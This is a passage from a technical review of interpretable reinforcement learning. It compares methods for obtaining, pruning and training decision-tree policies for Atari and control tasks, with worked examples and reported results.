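On nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary deep networks that used pixels, and slightly better on five of the games. The comparison favoured SCoBots somewhat, because people had removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards. In skiing, SCoBots reached human scores only with the extra rewards. Without them, both SCoBots and the deep networks did worse than random play.

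Relations between objects matter more to a tree than to a network. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them and left only the objects' properties, the tree agents got worse on six of the nine games, while the neural version got noticeably worse on only one. A network can calculate the distance between two objects internally, but a tree that compares one number at a time with a threshold needs many comparisons to approximate it.

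### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of a SCoBot trained on Pong and found that it chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of more than 0.99.

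The researchers tested this by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of the SCoBot and of deep networks trained on the original game fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, a post-hoc method that highlights the parts of the screen that seem to affect a network's choice, had not revealed this problem. They marked the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible things to attend to.

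The researchers fixed this simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible, by returning steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach.

This is good evidence that a readable policy can expose a fault that high scores and importance maps miss. But the tree alone did not explain why the agent won. The researchers also had to look at how the opponent moved, and they needed the experiment to confirm that the agent would fail without it. The tree was also easy to read, because it compared two named objects and anyone who knows Pong would be surprised to find the ball missing.

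### What a neural extractor hides

In these experiments, the extractor read the objects' positions from the game's memory, so it was almost perfect. A robot with a camera has no such memory and would normally need a neural network to find the objects. As with the hybrid that classified birds, the tree would then explain only the last step, from the listed objects to the action.

If the network detects a ball where there is only a reflection, the tree treats the reflection as a ball, and its path still looks reasonable. A reader who suspects an error can compare the network's list of objects with the picture, which is easier than checking a network that maps pixels directly to actions. But this comparison only catches errors in the frames that someone checks.

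Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect extractor by omitting objects 5% of the time and adding random errors to their positions, typically of about three pixels. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. However, a neural network chose these agents' actions, so the test doesn't show how well the trees would handle such errors. Random errors are also relatively easy to tolerate because the next frame will probably be right, whereas a real network might miss the ball every time it passes in front of a bright background.

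The list of concepts can also be incomplete. In Ms. Pac-Man the agent has to find its way through a maze, and a list of objects and distances does not describe the walls. Delfosse and colleagues leave such games to future work.

### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are expensive, so researchers often count a policy's leaves instead. This makes it hard to compare a tree with a formula or a small neural network, which have no leaves. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that work for any kind of policy. The time a computer needs to choose one action stands in for the effort of working it out by hand, and the size of the program in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it. These correspond to Lipton's distinction between following one prediction and understanding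 the whole model.

Before measuring, the researchers rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time, a step they call unfolding. For example, a linear policy for a car that must climb a hill becomes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, followed by comparisons to find the largest. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same score regardless of size, because standard software hides the individual operations.

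Kohler and colleagues distilled trained neural networks into about 40,000 smaller policies: ordinary trees, trees that test weighted sums, linear policies and small neural networks. About 35,000 were for eight simple control tasks, 5,000 for four simulated robots and only 400 for four Atari games, where the policies took lists of objects as input instead of pixels.

Whether making a policy readable reduced its reward depended on the task. The small policies almost always matched the networks they imitated on simple control tasks, but fell short on average on the robot tasks and Atari games. In a spacecraft-landing task, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network offered the best compromise between simplicity and reward. In Pong, a tree offered the best compromise, and only sufficiently simple policies solved the game. None of the policies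 tested solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 numbers in its state.

Ringer and Tokic got similar results. They reduced a Cart-Pole tree from eight leaves to six without hurting its performance, but in most tasks the reward fell sharply once the tree became too small. For two simulated robots, even trees with up to 1,024 leaves earned only 56% and 46% of the original network's reward. Other small policies might still work, because both studies looked only for ones that imitate a particular network.

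The two measures also rank the readability of policies differently. Trees did better than neural networks on time, because a tree follows only one path to choose an action. On size, a neural network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues see this as support for their measures, since Lipton had argued that a compact network may be easier to understand than a deep tree.

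Neither measure depends on what the inputs mean. A computer checks a pixel's brightness as quickly as it checks whether the ball is above the paddle, and unfamiliar concepts, which slowed readers in the alien experiments, don't slow it down. The measures are useful for comparing policies with the same inputs, but a good score does not show that anyone would understand the policy.

### Tests with people

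Silva and colleagues tested policies on people, comparing a tree, a rule list and a neural network as aids to human decisions. Participants rated the tree and the list as more helpful than the network, and were also more efficient with them by an objective measure (both *p* < 0.001). This supports the use of trees and lists, but a neural network is an easy baseline to beat, since few people could work through one by hand. The result also does not show whether people could foresee how an episode would end.

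Later tests have the same gap. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026) describe the same two tasks. In the first, people see a state from an Atari game and a readable policy, and predict which action the agent will take. In the second, they watch pairs of clips, one of the original agent and one of its readable replacement, and rate on a five-point scale how much they trust each agent's decisions.

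The first task tests whether people can follow a path, as experiments on classifiers do. The second measures whether people trust the agent, but not whether it deserves their trust. A clip of the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle would show excellent play, so viewers would have good reason to trust it. Experimenters could set a more demanding test by showing people the policy, telling them that the opponent is about to become invisible, and asking what will happen. People who understand the policy should predict that the agent will fail.

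### When does a small good policy exist?

*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) studies mazes with *k* box-shaped obstacles in *d* dimensions, where the agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. It proves that, for these mazes, a tree whose depth grows only in proportion to log *k* + 2^*d* can represent an optimal policy.

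In two dimensions, the proof starts by extending the sides of every obstacle across the whole maze and drawing two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangular cells. Mansour and colleagues show that some shortest route always goes from corner to corner, so a standard shortest-path algorithm only has to consider the corners. The tree then works in two stages:

1. It finds the agent's cell by binary search, first among the vertical lines and then among the horizontal ones. Each question rules out about half of the remaining lines.
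2. It compares the cell's four corners by adding the distance to each corner to the remaining distance from there to the goal. If one corner is 3 steps away with 10 more to go, and another is 5 steps away with 7 more to go, the agent heads for the second.

This tree is more informative than the Cart-Pole tree. Its leaves contain destinations and its tests include the remaining distance, so the reader can see the purpose of a move.

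The term 2^*d* is the number of corners of a cell in *d* dimensions. It is small in two or three dimensions but reaches 1,024 in ten. The result covers mazes in which every move works as planned, or in which each move has the same fixed chance of leaving the agent where it is. Other kinds of randomness remain an open problem.

The title's claim also depends on using depth to measure interpretability. With 100 obstacles in two dimensions, there can be 201 lines in each direction. Finding the cell takes about 16 questions and choosing a corner takes three more, which a patient person could follow. But the lines create up to 40,804 cells, and this construction gives each free cell at least one leaf of its own, so the tree can have tens of thousands of leaves and isn't sparse. Kohler and colleagues similarly question how Mansour and colleagues can be sure that such trees are interpretable. The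 second stage tests weighted sums of coordinates, and Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found models with equations harder to understand than ordinary trees.

The idea behind the proof may apply more widely. Many tasks have several optimal policies, and some are much simpler than others. If the goal is three squares to the right and three squares up in an open grid, there are 20 shortest routes. A policy that goes right until it is below the goal and then up needs one question, while a policy that zigzags is just as fast but needs more.

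This resembles the argument that a large Rashomon set of classifiers probably contains a simple one, but researchers have not yet established the same for policies. Gross and colleagues' taxi experiment uses a stricter definition of a Rashomon set, in which the policies must behave identically and differ only internally. For example, the fuel level was the second most important feature in some of their networks, while the taxi's horizontal position was second in others. The experiment shows that one pattern of behaviour can have many explanations, but not how many different policies would perform almost as well or whether any of them is small.

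Having many near-optimal policies can also make auditing harder, because policies that earn nearly the same reward may still act very differently in states the auditor hasn't checked. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) studies how many queries an auditor needs when the policy is a black box. To do this, it measures the variety of near-optimal policies by how often they take each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. An auditor who can read the policy does not have to rely on queries alone.

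Rudin and colleagues also wanted a simple way to tell in advance whether a small policy is worth searching for. The closest work so far is by Kohler and colleagues, who trained a random forest to predict from features of each task how readable their best policies were. The number of values in the state was the most useful predictor, with 81% of the forest's total feature importance when readability was measured by time and 36% when it was measured by size. This fits the failure on Seaquest, but the analysis covers only 16 tasks, and the number of values depends partly on how someone chose to describe the state.

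## How is a tree extracted from a trained neural policy?

The usual way to get a tree policy is distillation, in which a tree learns to imitate a trained neural network. This turns a problem about delayed rewards into ordinary classification, where each state is an example and the network's action is its label. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) draws on an earlier finding that deep networks often outperform simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, a tree may be able to represent what the network learned, even if training the tree directly could not have reached the same standard.

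### Why recorded actions are not enough

The simplest approach, behaviour cloning, records the network as it acts and fits a tree to the recorded states and actions. But a good network visits only good states, so when the tree makes a small mistake, it takes the agent to a state that the recordings don't cover, where another mistake is more likely.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly a tree's mistakes can compound. Suppose a tree disagrees with the network in 0.1% of the recorded states, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If mistakes did not affect later states, the tree would average 0.1 mistakes per episode. But if the first mistake leads to unfamiliar states where every later action is also wrong, the average is about five. In general, the tree's total loss can exceed the network's by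 as much as *T*²ε, where *T* is the number of steps and ε is the error rate on the recorded states, so doubling the episode length can quadruple the extra loss.

More recordings of an expert may not improve a policy trained to copy it. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a video game by copying a human player on a track that floats in space. Additional laps of training data did not make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learner often got stuck against one, a position that never appeared in its training data.

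### DAgger: learning from the tree's own mistakes

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is Ross and colleagues' solution. It collects states by running the learner and asks the expert what it would have done in each one. For a tree and a neural network, it works as follows:

1. Run the network for some episodes, record the states and label each one with the network's action.
2. Fit a tree to the labelled states.
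3. Run the tree, and label the states it visits with the action the network would have taken there.
4. Add these to all the earlier examples and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat the last two steps for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best in a separate test.

If an early tree drives the kart towards the edge, the next round's examples show how to steer away from it. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off. A neural network is a particularly convenient expert for this because it can label any number of states, including unusual ones, with little computation.

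In Kohler and colleagues' comparison of about 40,000 distilled policies, DAgger also clearly outperformed behaviour cloning on both the simple control tasks and the simulated robots.

DAgger's guarantee replaces *T*²ε with *uT*ε, plus a constant, where ε is the error rate on the states that the learner visits and *u* is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, *u* is small. If one wrong push makes the pole fall and ends the episode, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than *T*²ε.

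### VIPER: weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the network as equally bad. VIPER, Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, also uses the network's action values, which estimate the total future reward after each action. It gives each state the weight

weight(*s*) = value of the best action in *s* − value of the worst action in *s*

Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new training set from the collected examples, choosing states in proportion to their weights. CART then fits the tree as usual.

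Suppose the actions in one state are worth 10 and 9.9, and those in another are worth 10 and 0. The weights are 0.1 and 10, so VIPER draws the second state 100 times as often. Suppose also that the data contain 90 states of the first kind and 10 of the second, and a small tree can get only one kind right. A tree trained with DAgger would get the 90 right and make 10 mistakes, each losing 10 in value, for a total loss of 100. Under VIPER's weights, the 10 states of the second kind make up about 92% of the new training set, so CART produces a tree that gets those right. This tree makes 90 mistakes, but its total loss is only 9.

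With more than two actions, the weight can overstate how much a mistake by the tree would lose. A state with action values of 10, 9.9 and 0 gets a weight of 10, even if the tree would only confuse the first two actions and lose at most 0.1.

This matters in Bastani and colleagues' motivating example. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor and can get a reward of 98.5 at the right end, or 99 by turning down just before the left end. The network goes left and then down. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the turn, but gets no reward. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and gets 98.5. Bastani and colleagues prove that counting disagreements favours the first policy, while counting the reward lost by each action favours the second. VIPER's weights do not measure exactly this loss, and they make no difference here because going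 down anywhere else in the corridor ends the episode with no reward, which gives every state on the way to the turn the same weight of 99.

When a network outputs only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of the action value. A state where the network assigns two actions probabilities of 99% and 1% gets a weight of 4.6, while a state where it assigns them 60% and 40% gets 0.4. These weights measure the network's confidence, which may be high even when the choice hardly matters.

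VIPER also lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because CART is not the type of learner the guarantee requires. In practice, VIPER relies on the final test to pick a good tree. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025), which applies VIPER to traffic signals, describes this test as an additional set of episodes.

### How large VIPER's trees are

Bastani and colleagues report the following results, with sizes that count both questions and leaves:

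| Task | Size of tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, moving the cart to the right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the highest possible. The Cart-Pole tree has one question and two leaves and is easy to read. The Atari Pong tree has 385 leaves, and the half-cheetah tree has 4,879. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove facts about them more easily than about networks, and for that purpose a tree with several hundred leaves is small.

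The Atari Pong tree took as inputs numbers describing the ball and the paddle it controlled, but not the opponent's paddle. It therefore could not have learned to follow the opponent's paddle, as the agent in Delfosse and colleagues' experiment did.

The weighting made the trees much smaller. For a perfect score of 21 in Atari Pong, DAgger needed a tree of size 7,967, more than ten times as large as VIPER's. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 and VIPER only 127, which is one sixth the size of VIPER's tree for a perfect score.

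Later results on harder tasks are less encouraging. *DiPRL* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that VIPER's trees matched the network on Cart-Pole but scored 0.55 against the network's 0.97 on DoorKey, where the agent must unlock a door, and 164 against 283 on a lunar-landing task. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) distils policies for a team of communicating agents that each observe 50 numbers. Each agent's tree has about 1,800 questions at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. Nobody could follow a tree of this size as a whole. The paper describes the features that the trees test most often, such as the distance to the nearest target, as an interpretable audit trail, but a count of features only summarises a tree.

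One alternative, MoËT, combines several trees. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that it beat VIPER on both reward and agreement with the network. However, the reader then has more than one tree to understand.

### Pruning a distilled tree

Some of a distilled tree's size is unnecessary. CART keeps splitting as long as it is allowed to, even on simple tasks, and the fitting process does not penalise extra leaves. Ringer and Tokic prune trees of up to 1,024 leaves step by step. After each step, they merge any two neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which does not change the policy's behaviour.

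They then compare three ways to cut the tree further. The first limits its depth, and the second stops splitting groups of states in which nearly all the labels agree. The third removes the least-visited parts in batches and runs the policy after each cut. If the reward falls too far, the algorithm restores the batch, splits it in half and tries each half to isolate the few parts that the policy needs. The third method did best on most tasks, probably because it is the only one that checks the reward while cutting.

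Reward did not always fall as the trees shrank. On a lunar-landing task with continuous controls, the tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90% of the network's reward, the one with 116 leaves earned 52%, and the one with 32 leaves earned 78%. The rewards had a spread of at least 90 points around averages of 138 to 237, so the exact order is uncertain, but a user who stopped shrinking the tree at the first large drop in reward might have missed a much smaller tree that earned more.

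The unpruned tree outscored its network, 233 to 149, on the version of lunar landing with discrete controls. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted and that simplifying it helped. For a simulated swimming robot, the tree and the network both earned 355. The large losses described earlier were on the half-cheetah and a walking robot. The trees' small size probably contributed, since Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree had almost five times as many leaves and kept 96% of its network's reward. However, the two studies used different networks, and Ringer and Tokic describe fitting their trees to states and actions generated by the network, without DAgger's later rounds. Some of the loss may therefore come from compounding mistakes.

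### SILVER: learning from borderline states

A tree needs to know where the network switches from one action to another, and most states are far from any such boundary. SILVER looks for the boundaries directly. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extends it from simple control tasks to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner:

1. A neural network condenses the screen into 16 numbers, which serve as features.
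2. For each recorded state, the method calculates Shapley values, which divide the credit for the policy's output among the features.
3. It sorts the states into as many groups as there are actions, so that states with similar Shapley values are together.
4. For each pair of groups, it finds a state about equally far from the centres of both, and asks the original policy which action it would take there.
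5. It fits a tree to these labelled states.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of actions, so the tree learns from only 36 states. The researchers distilled three networks for each game, each trained with a different algorithm. In Ms. Pac-Man, one tree slightly outscored its network and the other two scored slightly lower. In Road Runner, two trees slightly outscored their networks. The networks may not have been playing especially well, which would partly explain why so few examples were enough.

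Like small trees over raw pixels, these trees are short but hard to understand. The first split in one of them tests whether "feature 12" is at most 14,173.283, and nobody knows what feature 12 represents. The researchers acknowledge this and hope that models trained on both images and text could supply meaningful features.

### The best imitator may not be the best tree

Distillation can miss the best small tree in two ways. First, CART is greedy, so its tree may not be the closest imitation possible at that size, though an exact search could in principle correct this. Second, and more fundamentally, the user wants high reward, and even the closest imitation of the neural policy may not be the tree of that size with the highest reward.

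Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, illustrate this with a grid of four cells. The agent can move in four directions, and the bottom-right cell is the goal. Once there, the agent stays and earns the same reward whatever it does. Suppose the teacher, the policy that the tree imitates, acts as follows:

| | Left column | Right column |
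|---|---|---|
| Top row | right | down |
| Bottom row | right | left (goal) |

This policy is optimal, since "left" is harmless at the goal. But it uses three actions, so a tree with one question, which has only two leaves, can't represent it. A one-question tree that goes right in the left column and down in the right column is also optimal. Another goes right in the left column and left in the right column, so from the top row it moves back and forth between the two top cells and never reaches the goal.

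Plain copying selects the bad tree because it matches more of the teacher's actions. In a ten-step recording that starts at the top left, the teacher takes two steps to reach the goal and spends the other eight there. The bad tree matches nine of the ten actions, while the optimal tree matches only two.

The teacher's choice at the goal depends on how its training algorithm breaks ties. When the algorithm always took the first of several equally good actions, it usually produced a teacher that went left at the goal. Over 100 runs, the teachers were optimal however they broke ties, but DAgger and VIPER found the optimal tree more often when ties were broken at random. With random ties, VIPER almost always found it. In theory, VIPER should not be affected at all, because every action at the goal has the same value and the state's weight should be zero. But the teacher's values are only estimates,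 so small errors may give the goal some weight. (The experiment is in a supplement that reviewers may not have checked.)

The example is tiny, but the same thing can happen whenever a small tree uses its few leaves to copy details of the network's behaviour that don't affect the reward. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) similarly notes that a small tree imitating a complex policy can perform poorly because it uses its limited capacity badly.

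Kohler, Akrour and Preux also tried training trees directly on reward, and conclude that imitation works better in practice. On Cart-Pole, with at most two questions on any path, a typical tree trained by imitation earned 185 out of 200 and the best earned 200. Direct training sometimes found good trees, but the trees it found most often earned 12 or less. They recommend that researchers focus on imitation or on trees whose shape is fixed in advance.

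This shows that imitation is the better of the methods tested, but not that it finds the best small trees. Cart-Pole is also an easy case, because a tiny tree can earn the maximum score. When a distilled tree falls far short of its network on a harder task, that result alone does not show whether a better tree of the same size exists. An easy precaution is to distil several equally good networks, since some may be much easier to imitate than others.

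### Replacing the network or explaining it

The right way to distil a tree depends on whether the tree will replace the network. If it will, only its reward matters, and its actions can differ from the network's. SILVER's tree for one of the Road Runner networks chose the same action as the network in only 54.7% of states, yet it scored higher. A linear model for one of the Ms. Pac-Man networks played badly even though it matched the network's action in 82.9% of states.

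If the network still chooses the actions and the tree only explains them, the tree should be judged by how often it agrees with the network. A tree that is wrong about the network's action in almost half of all states is a poor explanation, however well it plays. VIPER's weighting is also unsuitable here, because it puts little weight on agreement in states where the choice of action matters little. Someone who asks why a robot turned left wants to know the real reason, even if turning right would have been almost as good.

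*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a tree in this second way. It distils the agent's policy into a tree with DAgger, then derives from the tree a description of the agent's behaviour that helps a language model explain the agent's actions. The tree never chooses an action, so its mistakes cannot take the agent into unfamiliar states, and the main argument against plain copying does not apply. But a mistake in the tree can lead to a fluent explanation of something the network did not do. Developers should measure how often the tree agrees with the network on the states the network visits, especially unusual ones, where people are most likely to ask for an explanation.

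## Can a tree policy be trained directly on reward?

A tree policy can be trained directly on reward, but so far this has worked well only on fairly simple tasks. A tree trained this way doesn't waste leaves on copying a network's behavior. But it is hard to train, for the same reason differentiable rule learners are. Training usually works through many small adjustments, and the answers to a tree's questions switch abruptly between "yes" and "no".

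### Soft questions that harden after training

Silva and colleagues get around this by training a soft tree, in which a question sends part of each state down both branches. The share that goes down the "yes" branch is

share(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(β·*x* − φ)))

where *x* is the list of measurements, β gives each measurement a weight, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharply the answer changes. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree averages the leaves according to the share that reaches each one. A small change in a weight or threshold now changes the action probabilities slightly, so the tree can learn as a neural network does.

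A soft tree is difficult to read because every question mixes all the measurements and every state reaches every leaf. Silva and colleagues therefore harden the tree after training. At each question, they keep only the measurement with the largest weight, rescale the threshold to match, and send each state down only one branch. At each leaf, they keep only the most probable action.

Hardening a soft tree can reverse its action. Suppose a one-question tree for Cart-Pole gives the pole's lean a weight of 0.6 and its swing a weight of 0.5, with a threshold of 0, an α of 5 and "push right" on the "yes" branch. The pole leans 1° to the right but is swinging back at 2° per step. The weighted sum is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so "push right" gets a share of only 12% and the soft tree will probably push left, which slows the swing. The hardened tree tests only the lean, which is above 0, and pushes right.

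The training algorithm also affects whether a tree policy learns good thresholds. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action, while policy-gradient methods directly raise the probability of actions that led to high reward. Silva and colleagues compared the two on their one-dimensional version of Cart-Pole, which has four states and a best threshold of 2.5. Q-learning's updates fell to zero at five thresholds, only one of which was the best, so training could stall at a worse one. The policy-gradient updates fell to zero only at 2.465 or 2.535, depending on where the agent started. Silva and colleagues therefore trained their trees with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

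They tested the trees on two standard tasks, a simulation in which two drones follow two wildfires, and a small battle from the game StarCraft II. The table shows average rewards:

| Policy | Cart-Pole | Lunar landing | Wildfires | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 88 | −87 | 6.6 |
| Soft tree | 500 | 98 | −32 | 6.6 |
| Soft tree after hardening | 499.5 | −88 | −36 | 4.2 |
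| Tree fitted to recorded actions | 66 | −281 | −68 | −3.0 |

Hardening barely hurt the Cart-Pole policy but ruined the landing policy. The hardened trees still performed far better than the trees in the last row, but those trees learned by plain copying, the weakest form of distillation.

The hardened wildfire tree outperformed even the neural network, and reading the tree shows how. It never moves a drone south or east, because the simulated fires always spread from south-east to north-west. It would probably fail on a fire that spread the other way.

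### Keeping the tree hard during training

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which removes the hardening step. During training, SYMPOL always acts with an ordinary tree, where each question tests one measurement and each state follows one branch. It treats the questions as soft only when calculating the updates.

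For example, suppose a question tests whether the speed is at most 0.50, and the speed is 0.52. The answer is "no", and raising the threshold to 0.51 wouldn't change it. In a soft version of the question, the same increase would move the answer slightly towards "yes". If "yes" leads to the better action, SYMPOL uses that shift as a signal to raise the threshold, and after enough updates the real answer becomes "yes". The signal is only approximate, but the reader gets exactly the tree that was used to collect the reward in training.

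Training a hard tree is unstable, because a new question at the root can redirect states throughout the tree. As training goes on, SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience before each update, up to 128 times the initial amount. It also uses a neural network to estimate how good each state is, but only during training.

Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with hardened soft trees and with trees distilled by a version of DAgger. The table gives the average reward over five training runs. Size is the number of questions plus leaves, averaged over the five tasks. In Acrobot, the agent must swing up a two-part arm.

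| Policy | Cart-Pole | Acrobot | Lunar landing | Mountain car | Pendulum | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 | 50.5 |
| Hardened soft tree | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 | 16.5 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 | 60.3 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 | 291.6 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 | – |

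SYMPOL's trees average about 26 leaves. They are smaller than the distilled trees but still take some effort to read. They outperformed distilled trees mainly on lunar landing and the pendulum, and did about as well as them on Acrobot and the mountain car. No tree came close to the network on lunar landing, including VIPER's, which scored −169 at depth eight.

SYMPOL did better in some grid worlds, where the inputs are categories such as "wall ahead". In the larger version of a task where the agent must get past lava, it scored 0.953, compared with 0.801 for VIPER at depth eight and 0.760 for the network.

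These scores depend heavily on the set-up. Hardened soft trees averaged 128 on Cart-Pole in Marton and colleagues' tests, but 499.5 in Silva and colleagues' own test. Silva and colleagues reported their best agents, whose trees had at most 32 leaves. Marton and colleagues used soft trees of depth seven, which can have 128 leaves and therefore many more questions that hardening can damage. VIPER's trees scored 0.96 on the DoorKey task in Marton and colleagues' tests, but only 0.55 in the *DiPRL* paper. In each case, the inventors of a rival method ran the comparison, so independent tests would be more convincing.

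Marton and colleagues say that SYMPOL loses no information between the tree it trains and the tree that acts. That tree is not necessarily the best of its size, and SYMPOL comes with no proof of how close it is to the best. In their 2026 paper on training trees by reinforcement learning, Kohler and colleagues say that such methods require the user to fix the tree's shape beforehand. If the tree is too large, someone has to prune it, and if it is too small, it may not be able to represent a good policy. SYMPOL starts with a full tree of depth seven and then removes questions whose answers are already certain, such as whether a value is at most 0.6 when an earlier answer has shown that it is at most 0.5.

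Vos and Verwer's DTPO (2024) also trains trees with policy gradients, but Marton and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Results from the two papers are not directly comparable, because Vos and Verwer measured an average of 367 for VIPER on Cart-Pole, while Marton and colleagues measured 457 to 480.

Training on reward also cannot fix a reward that fails to capture the designer's aim. In one grid world, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. An agent trained with SYMPOL solved it every time, but its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid the lava, not to look for the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the agent recognised the goal and could reach it in different layouts.

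### Computing the best tree for a known MDP

If the designer has a complete table of the transitions and rewards, a solver can search for the best tree directly, as exact methods do for classifiers, instead of having an agent learn by trial and error. Vos and Verwer's OMDT (2023) does this with mixed-integer programming.

The search is harder than for a classifier because the branches of the tree are no longer independent. An action in a left-hand leaf can send the agent to states that belong to the right-hand branch, which changes how much each leaf there matters. The solver therefore has to keep track of how often the agent visits each state. It counts discounted visits, in which a visit after *t* steps counts as γ^*t*, and requires that

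visits to a state = probability of starting there + γ × visits that lead into it

In the four-cell grid from the last section, the goal is at the bottom right, and every action there earns 1. If γ is 0.9 and the agent starts at the top left, moves right and then moves down, it makes 1 discounted visit to the top-left cell, 0.9 to the top-right cell and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 to the goal. This satisfies the rule for the goal, because 0.9 × (0.9 + 8.1) = 8.1. Each visit to the goal earns 1, so the return is also 8.1.

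If the policy doesn't have to be a tree, a linear program with no whole-number variables can find how often to visit each state for the highest return. OMDT adds the constraint that the policy must take the same action in all states that reach the same leaf, which requires whole-number variables to record each state's leaf. With 5,000 states and eight leaves, there can be 40,000 of these variables. As with classifiers, the solver proves that its tree is optimal within the size limit if it finishes, and gives a bound on how far the tree can fall short if it stops early.

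*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) reports that OMDT was practical for MDPs with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states and trees up to a depth of about five to seven. On some larger problems, such as tic-tac-toe, OMDT took hours to overtake VIPER.

SPOT, their own method, avoids solving the whole problem at once. It starts with a random tree and repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate the value of every state under the current tree, and how often the agent visits it.
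2. Score every action in every state as its immediate reward plus γ times the current value of the state it leads to.
3. Find the tree whose actions have the highest total score, weighting each state by its visits.

Suppose the current tree is the bad one from the last section, which moves right in the left column and left in the right column. With γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 10 under this tree, the bottom-left cell 9 and the two top cells 0. The best-scoring action is therefore "down" in both top cells and "right" in the bottom-left cell. At the goal, every action scores the same. A tree that splits only on whether the agent is in the top row can take the best action in every cell, so SPOT selects that tree, which happens to be optimal.

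In the third step, the scores and visits are fixed, so the choice of an action in one state no longer affects any other state. This makes the problem much more like classification. SPOT solves it by branch and bound, branching only on the tree's questions and leaf actions, because these determine which leaf each state reaches. The number of branching variables therefore no longer grows with the number of states. To save more time, SPOT can also hold a random part of the tree fixed in each round. Xiong and colleagues report that it is about ten times as fast as earlier methods and can handle larger MDPs.

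In return, SPOT gives up OMDT's guarantee that the final tree is optimal. It guarantees only an optimal solution to each round's problem. It scores each action as if the old policy took over after one step. If a small tree cannot take the best action everywhere, SPOT accepts worse actions in states that the old policy rarely visited, even though the new policy may visit them often.

Both methods need a finite list of states with known transition probabilities, which is realistic for a board game or a small inventory problem but not for a robot with a camera. A continuous task such as Cart-Pole would first have to be divided into a manageable number of states.

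### Letting the agent build the tree

In 2021, Topin and colleagues proposed a different approach, the iterative bounding MDP, which hides the state from the agent. The agent starts with only the lowest and highest possible value of each measurement. It can narrow these bounds with a test such as "is *x* at most 1?", or it can take an ordinary action, after which the bounds return to their full range. An ordinary action earns its usual reward, and a test earns a fixed reward ζ (zeta), which the designer chooses.

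In the four-cell grid, *x* and *y* both run from 0 to 2. The agent starts at the top left, where *x* is 0.5 and *y* is 1.5, and a good episode goes as follows:

| Step | Cell | Known bounds | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | top left | *x* 0–2, *y* 0–2 | ask "*x* at most 1?" (yes) | ζ |
| 1 | top left | *x* 0–1, *y* 0–2 | move right | 0 |
| 2 | top right | *x* 0–2, *y* 0–2 | ask "*x* at most 1?" (no) | ζ |
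| 3 | top right | *x* 1–2, *y* 0–2 | move down | 0 |
| 4 | goal | *x* 0–2, *y* 0–2 | ask "*x* at most 1?" (no) | ζ |
| 5 | goal | *x* 1–2, *y* 0–2 | move down | 1 |

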